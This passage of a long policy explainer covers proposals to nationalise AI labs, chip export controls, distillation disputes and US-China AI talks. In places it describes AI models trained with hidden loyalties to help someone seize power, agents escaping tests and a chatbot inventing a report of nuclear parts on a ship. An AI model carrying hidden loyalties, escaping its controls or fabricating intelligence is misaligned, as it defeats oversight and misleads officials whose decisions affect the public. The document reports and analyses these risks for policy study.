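The original Defense Production Act of 1950 also let the government requisition property. Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to nationalise OpenAI would almost certainly need a new law.

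The Constitution would also require the government to pay fair compensation. If Anthropic reaches the $2 trillion valuation in its prospectus, buying that one company would cost more than the government spends on defence in a year. Even after a purchase, staff might leave, including the researchers who know how to build the next model, because a law could move the model weights to a government server but couldn't compel people to work there.

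Some people think nationalizing AI companies would be worth the trouble. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), published in June, almost five months before Ackerman's article, takes the opposite view. It argues that every major new technology brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, always with the same argument. That pattern is a fair reason to be wary of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether AI is different from earlier technologies.

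### Would one project be harder to rob?

Aschenbrenner says security alone justifies a government project. He doubts that any private company could stop China from stealing model weights if China made that its top priority. The government can vet staff, watch for foreign agents and guard buildings in ways a company can't. One project would also have fewer sites to protect than several competing labs.

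Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that the effect of a single project on security is unclear. A single project would be easier to guard, but rivals would try harder to get into it because it would be a more valuable target. Despite the Manhattan Project's walls, censors and armed guards, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave its bomb design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

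Merging the labs would also take time. Estimates of the American lead over China range from about three months to a year, and a difficult merger could use up much of that lead. Guarding the weights would not prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a public model's answers.

The lightest option in the table seems to offer most of the security benefit. Agencies could vet people with access to model weights, warn labs about particular spies, and try to break into the labs' systems to find weaknesses before attackers do. A lab may resist measures that slow its researchers if a competitor doesn't adopt them. Congress could fix that by setting the same minimum standard for every frontier lab.

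### Who would control a single project

Forethought thinks that centralising AI development in a single project would, on balance, be a bad idea, mainly because it would put too much power in too few hands. Its later report, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), explains how AI could help someone seize power. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police officers and civil servants, who can refuse. AI systems that did their jobs could make their cooperation unnecessary.

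The report describes several ways this could happen. Leaders might deploy military AI that is loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone inside a lab might train a model with a hidden loyalty, which could be passed on to later models that it helps build. Or a small group might keep the strongest strategy or hacking capabilities for itself. All of these are easier with only one developer, because no rival lab has comparable models that could expose the plot or help others resist it.

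Aschenbrenner applies the same fear to private companies. He thinks the head of a lab with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, and that a president answerable to courts, Congress and military law is a safer choice. He notes that the American armed forces could already seize power, but old institutions and habits have stopped them.

It would be reckless to let a chief executive control AI that amounts to a weapon, but putting one lab under the president isn't the only alternative. If several labs operated under binding law, no single person would be in charge, and the labs could refuse government demands. Anthropic, for example, refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and sued the government after being punished for it. The head of a merged project would have found either step much harder, because the president could presumably dismiss them.

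How well the checks work also depends on who is using them. When Trump was asked in June whether Anthropic or its chief executive was a threat to national security, he answered "not now, but a week ago, maybe", according to ARY News' *Trump says Anthropic no longer a national security threat*. Even the Sanders bill, which lets the president remove commissioners only for misconduct or neglect, may protect them less than it appears to. In 2025 the Supreme Court repeatedly let Trump keep officials with similar protection out of their jobs while they challenged their dismissals.

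If a central project happens anyway, its design will matter a great deal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes government control and proposes seven features to make it less dangerous. Forethought's similar recommendations include training AI systems to obey the law whoever gives the orders, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and giving several branches of government access to the strongest models.

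### How China might respond

A national AI project that used several gigawatts of power would be impossible to hide, whereas the Manhattan Project's leaders could hope to keep their work secret from enemies. China would have to decide how to respond.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. Supporters want the United States to get there first because they believe superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But if China believes that too, it has a strong reason to attack before it loses. Racing would also leave less time to ensure that anyone could control the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be better off agreeing not to race. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds that predictions like Aschenbrenner's can help cause the race they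 describe, because officials who expect a race begin to prepare for it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that a Manhattan Project for AI would probably provoke sabotage by rival countries. If one country openly tried to build superintelligence, its rivals could begin by spying, then corrupt the training run with a cyberattack and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every country knows this, each has a reason to hold back. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

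The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold replied that countries can't see one another's progress well enough for this kind of deterrence to work. Satellites can find a data centre but can't detect a better training method, so a government might miss a dangerous project or bomb a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered that deterrence has never depended on perfect information or exact red lines, and that uncertainty can make a country cautious.

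Arnold has the stronger argument, at least for now. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur would have to strike first, based on a guess about a rival's progress. If dangerous models need less compute each year, as Anthropic expects, rivals will learn less from a country's data centres and the guess will get harder. Bombing an American data centre would also be an act of war whether the Pentagon or Microsoft owned it.

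American companies are already building data centers large enough for China to see from space. A government project might therefore add little to what Chinese officials know about American computing power, but it would change what they believe that power is for. However, a president in charge of the only American project could stop it with one order, which no official can now do to several competing labs. That would make it easier for the United States to keep its side of an agreement to slow down, if China offered one.

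## Export controls on chips and the dispute over copying American models

The United States began trying to slow Chinese AI development long before it had any prospect of an agreement with China. In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to sell the fastest AI chips to China, and normally refused to grant one. American officials now also accuse Chinese companies of making up for scarce chips by training their models on answers from American models.

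### Why chips, and how a rule reaches foreign factories

Chips are easier to stop at a border than ideas, data or engineers, and very few companies can make good ones. Nvidia and its American rival AMD both rely on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the smallest features. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

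American law covers a chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if the chip never enters the United States. The foreign direct product rule requires a licence for a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or design software, so the rule also stops TSMC from making advanced AI chips for a Chinese designer such as Huawei. TSMC complies because it could otherwise lose its American tools and customers. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this approach to more of the equipment that foreign companies make for chip factories.

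### How officials measure a chip

Officials score a chip by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so both formats give the same score and a manufacturer can't lower it by choosing which one to quote.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion, for a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368.

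The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires a licence to export a data centre chip to China if its performance score is 4,800 or more. The H100 scores more than three times that. Slower chips also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise wire many of them together. This density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scores at least 2,400 needs a licence if its density is at least 1.6, and one that scores at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 scores 2,368 and has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 2.9. It therefore falls just below both the 2,400 score limit and the 3.2 density limit.

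| Nvidia chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Score | Rule for sales to China in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Licence required since April 2025, despite the low score |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | Licence required |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Licence required, with case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | Licence required and normally refused |

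The score does not account for memory. The H20 can read its memory faster than the H100 can, and a chip answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching a model's weights from memory. The H20 was therefore good for running models, although it was poor for training them.

### Four years of changing rules

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that had both a high score and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection and sold the resulting chips, the A800 and H800, to China for about a year. The October 2023 rules dropped the connection test and added the density test. They also kept the licence requirement for all of China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* notes. From November 2023 a company with a Chinese parent needed a licence wherever it was, so a Chinese firm couldn't have the chips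 delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia without one.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule meant to control chip exports worldwide. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on how many they could import, and China remained barred. The rule also required licences to export the weights of certain advanced closed models. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. It didn't formally withdraw most of the rule, including the control on weights, until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which parts still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* describes guidance from May 2026 in which the bureau clarified that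 the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers abroad was still in force.

Policy on the H20 changed even faster. The Trump administration halted exports in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in the meantime. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

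In December 2025, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20, with the government taking 25%. This payment was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips first. Chips from Taiwan therefore had to pass through American customs on the way to China, which let the government charge a 25% import tariff instead. The rule also capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers and excluded chips that scored 21,000 or more, including Blackwell chips.

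The H200 decision made little difference to sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Yet in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Part of the delay was in Beijing, which was approving imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, and that each had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside mainland China. By early December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip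 Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab can rent computing power instead of owning chips. For example, it can send its data over the internet to a Malaysian data centre with a Singaporean owner, train a model there and download it. No chip goes to China or to a Chinese-owned company, so the older rules largely didn't cover this arrangement.

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined performance score of 12,000,000. That is about 758 H200s or 333 Blackwell B200s, a tiny fraction of the chips in a frontier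 lab's data centres. Running at 40% of their top speed, 758 H200s would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that bring a model under California's frontier AI law.

An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings. If two linked sites each rent 500 H200s to Chinese customers, their combined score is 15.8 million, which exceeds the limit. The rule also applies when an operator changes its customers after the chips arrive.

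Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the commerce secretary considered the risk of diversion in these countries "higher-than-normal".

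The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. The bureau was pressing its staff to approve H200 sales, so it was perhaps an unlikely author of a stricter rule.

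The rule's early effects suggest that Chinese companies were renting a lot of computing power. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm expects Chinese labs to do more of their training at home and use overseas chips to run the finished models.

### Bills in Congress and checks on chips' location

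An agency can undo its own rule, as the H20 reversal showed. Members of both parties now want Congress to write some of the controls into law, and have attached three measures to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and, if they didn't act within 150 days, would apply American controls to their companies. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to check that chips stay where they are supposed to be. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House published the defense bill's text on 8 December and could vote within days, and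 that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access.

The measures gained support after revelations about a personal relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former executive of Megaspeed, a company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. He also acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

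The strictest kind of location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets the reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can't shorten this time, and adding a delay only makes the chip look further away.

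The check works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip. A chip that is switched off doesn't respond, so officials would still have to visit the data centre to find out whether it was stolen or broken. The check also can't detect a Chinese customer renting a chip that is where it should be.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March doesn't require this method. The Commerce Department could instead accept audits of a data centre's stock, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so an operator might have time to hide a problem before the inspectors arrived. The department could fix this by requiring visits at short notice.

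Industry groups have fought the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, had privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In late November, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its tracking software, which makes the association's claim hard to defend.

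A better objection to location checks is commercial. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that a technology industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google warned congressional leaders that even the impression of growing government control would make foreign buyers distrust American products. A location check needn't give anyone the power to shut a chip down, but a foreign ministry buying 10,000 chips may not be willing to trust that it doesn't.

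### How much computing power reached China anyway

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including their share of server and cooling power, or fewer of the newer, faster chips.

An earlier estimate was much lower. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Their estimate covers a single year, while the SemiAnalysis figure is a running total. Researchers also have to infer these numbers from court cases, resale listings, shipping data and interviews, each of which misses different things.

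China makes fewer AI chips than it wants. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C has a total processing performance of roughly 12,800, so 600,000 of them would equal about 485,000 H100s. If these figures are roughly right, the restricted Nvidia chips already in China are worth about two years of Huawei's planned output of its best chip, which suggests both extensive smuggling and a serious domestic shortage.

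Equipment is the main reason for the shortage. China's leading chipmaker can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines and has to print fine features in several passes on older ones, which is slower and ruins more chips. Memory is also scarce. Equipment controls are harder to evade than chip controls, because a smuggler can carry chips in a suitcase, but an extreme ultraviolet machine weighs more than 150 tonnes and needs regular service from the manufacturer.

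### The gap between Chinese and American models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available American models on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download. In October, the research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Dario Amodei estimates that the American lead is six to twelve months.

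These estimates measure different things. Raschka used an index of many general tests, while Epoch AI looked only at hacking. A model can do well on familiar exam questions and still struggle with the many steps needed to break into a network. Neither comparison includes the models that American labs keep private, though Amodei can see those at his own company.

The method also makes the measured lag fluctuate. To measure it, a researcher takes a Chinese model's score and looks up when an American model first reached it. If a Chinese model comes out on 1 December with a score that an American model reached on 1 September, the lag that day is three months. If no better Chinese model appears by 1 March, the lag will be six months, even though Chinese developers have not become worse at building models.

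None of these figures shows what the gap would have been without export controls. The American lead is still only months long after four years of controls, so the controls haven't stopped China from competing. But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The lag in model quality also doesn't capture the full effect of a chip shortage. A Chinese lab may have enough chips to train one excellent model but too few to serve hundreds of millions of users or run as many experiments as an American rival.

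### The dispute over distillation

Distillation helps a lab get more out of limited chips. The lab sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. American labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about labs doing it with another lab's models.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The advisory created no new penalties. Distillation isn't itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The technique is standard, but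 that doesn't address the complaint about broken contracts and disguised accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

People who follow China's progress closely disagree about how much of it distillation explains. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

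A rough calculation supports the second view. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), they would total 32 billion tokens. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion, about 500 times as many. A lab still needs its own data, engineers and many chips to build a model good enough to benefit from copied answers. DeepSeek has also published training methods that other labs have adopted, and it can't have copied those from Claude's answers.

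A lab gives a model most of its knowledge in the first stage of training and much of its skill at reasoning and using tools in a far smaller second stage, where a few billion tokens of excellent examples can save months of work. Taking those examples from American models, a practice known as distillation, would help explain how Chinese labs can follow a new American model so quickly. It would also limit how far they can get, because a lab that learns mainly from a rival's answers will find it hard to overtake the rival. Distillation therefore probably explains more of the speed of China's catch-up than of its underlying ability.

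Chip controls can't do much to stop this copying, because it relies on text that the labs sell to the public. The labs can check customers' identities, look for suspicious patterns of questions and hide their models' reasoning, but each of these measures also inconveniences honest customers. The government could put the accused companies on a trade blacklist, but that threat is weaker because they already can't freely buy the best American chips.

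### Time gained and sales lost

Supporters of controls argue that compute still matters, and that a lead of even a few months gives American labs and officials time to find out what a new model can do before a rival has one. Controls also give American negotiators something to offer in talks with Beijing, though they can make that concession only once. A government that allows chip sales in return for a share of the revenue also signals to Beijing that it will relax security restrictions for money.

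Nvidia and its allies reply that controls push Chinese customers towards Huawei, which then uses the profits to develop better chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China and would bear much of the cost of the MATCH Act. Beijing argues that such measures threaten global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

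The argument that export controls push China towards self-reliance has weakened since the H200 went on sale. When Washington allowed China to buy this powerful chip, Beijing rationed its companies' purchases, and in the second quarter of 2026 H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before the 2022 controls. The controls may well have made that effort more urgent, and they have guaranteed Huawei a market. But Beijing limits imports even when Washington allows them, so it is unlikely to give up on domestic chips if the controls are relaxed.

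Export controls can target chips or the equipment used to make them. Chips are easy to smuggle and even easier to rent, and buyers have responded to each new rule by looking for another gap. Equipment controls are harder to evade and limit how many chips China can make, but they depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose the sales.

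## Talks between the United States and China on AI

The United States can restrict chip sales on its own, but it needs China's cooperation to keep an AI accident from turning into a military crisis or to slow development in both countries at once. The two governments have discussed these subjects on and off since 2023, and by early December 2026 they had a few sentences of matching text and a plan for an emergency channel.

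### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Both governments called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, 2024), but they issued no joint text. American officials said they had raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials said they had protested against American restrictions on their industry. Four people who were there recalled that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

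On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no agreement, but both governments included the commitment in their published accounts, so each can quote the other's words. The commitment required little of either country, since neither was planning to let software launch missiles, and it doesn't cover AI that detects an attack or recommends a response. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for red lines that both can accept. For instance, they might let AI sort radar data but never transmit a launch order.

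The Geneva talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis attributes the lapse mainly to how the American side had staffed the talks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the talks' results "modest".

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The White House fact sheet promoted the visit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

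That spring, an AI error nearly caused a confrontation at sea, according to a CNN report of 18 September that the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026) recounts in an essay on the website Huxiu. During the conflict with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it didn't know of the incident.

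Two days after CNN's story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, for eight hours in New York. China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Wang suspects that the ship incident led to the plan for an emergency channel. But neither government has linked the two, and Reuters had reported plans for an AI dialogue in July.

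Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the fullest written text so far. Each government published its own list of results, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI. Both passages set up a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next meeting is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

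The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The choice of word hardly matters, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious when only one government has described an agreement.

That caution applies to the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according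 to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xinhua's account mentions human control of AI in general but not military decisions or the incident channel.

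Xi may well have agreed in conversation, since the promise resembles the one he made in Lima. But Bessent first used the phrase "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target, and later "no major military operation", which might cover only the start of a campaign. A written text would have to settle questions such as whether choosing the kinds of target in advance, as the Pentagon's directive allows, counts as human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

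### How an incident channel could work

Bessent wants each country to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. The two governments haven't said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Wang says the governments still disagree about who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

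Suppose that in March 2027, pumps begin to fail at water companies in three American states. Investigators find an AI agent attacking the companies' control software from rented servers in Singapore. The agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model, which proves very little about who is behind the attack. It could be Chinese intelligence, a criminal gang or a third country that wants China to be blamed. Or a Chinese lab's agent may have escaped from a test, as several American companies' models did in 2026.

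If an AI-enabled cyber incident hit the United States, American officials would probably suspect the Chinese government first. According to China-US Focus, they already accuse Chinese hackers of looking for ways to disrupt an American military response in a crisis. The Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation.

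With a working channel, an American duty officer could send Beijing the server addresses and a sample of the agent's commands at 3 a.m., and Chinese officials would ask their labs to check. If one lab recognised its test agent at 5 a.m., Beijing could tell Washington that the lab would shut it down at 5:20. If the attack then stopped on time, the Americans would know that someone in China controlled the agent. They still wouldn't know whether the attack was an accident, because an intelligence service could also stop an attack and blame a lab. But the pumps would be safe, and officials would have time to examine the evidence before deciding whether to retaliate. If no lab recognised the agent, the two governments could at least ask Singapore to disconnect the servers.

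The United States would also have to use the channel to warn China, but officials can't warn Beijing about an escaped American model if the company hasn't told them. California usually gives companies 15 days to report, which is far too slow for this, and no federal statute sets a shorter deadline.

### What hotlines and incident agreements achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to help it, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war.

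A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents is a closer precedent for Bessent's idea. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The following year the two navies agreed on rules for ships that met at sea, such as not aiming guns at each other in mock attacks, and their officers met every year to go over complaints. Dangerous encounters became less common but didn't stop, and in 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea. None of these agreements limited how many weapons either country built.

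Political disputes have interrupted military contact between China and the United States. The two countries signed a maritime agreement in 1998 that provides for regular talks between their armed forces, but China cancelled the meetings in August 2022 after the speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, nevertheless takes the agreement as a model. It argues that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful.

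Trade officials now run the AI dialogue, which gives it regular meetings but also exposes it to every tariff dispute. A link between separate technical offices in each country would be harder to cut off during a dispute if they exchanged test messages every day, much as operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline tested their line every hour during the Cold War.

### What each side could check

An incident channel doesn't require much trust, because a false warning would do limited damage. An agreement to limit AI development requires a lot of trust, because a country that secretly continued development could gain a large advantage. Verification is the means of checking that the other side is keeping its word.

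| What inspectors want to know | How they could check | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Many small sites; what the computers are doing |
| How many chips a country has | Factory and sales records, visits, location checks | Smuggled chips and older stock |
| How much computing a training run used | Chip counts, activity logs, repeating parts of the run | Work on undeclared chips; forged logs |
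| How capable the models are | Tests of models that the lab hands over, interviews with staff | Models the lab hides; better training methods |

Inspectors could estimate the most training a data centre can do by counting its chips. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s draws roughly 140 megawatts, so it is very hard to hide. At 40% of their top speed, the chips would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, so the site could complete about one training run of that size each month. Inspectors wouldn't know from the count whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

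In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check how a lab had trained a model. During training, the chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model's weights. The lab would later give inspectors a record of the data and steps it had used, and the inspectors would repeat some randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. If the lab had falsified 5% of the parts, inspectors who repeated 60 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified part (1 − 0.95^60).

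No two rival countries have tried using chip records to verify each other's AI activity. The chips would have to record their activity accurately even if their owner tried to tamper with them, and inspectors would need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak the lab's secrets. Suspicion about the hardware is already high. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in its H20 chip.

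Inspectors would also need an accurate starting count of China's chips. Estimates of how many restricted Nvidia chips have entered China differ enormously, so the United States couldn't tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete. A small hidden stock of chips will become more useful as training gets more efficient.

Promises about military AI are even harder to verify. A photograph of a drone doesn't show whether a person has to approve its targets, and the drone's owner can change that requirement with a software update. Even if the two countries put the understanding Bessent described in writing, they would mostly have to trust each other to follow it.

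### Do both governments fear losing control?

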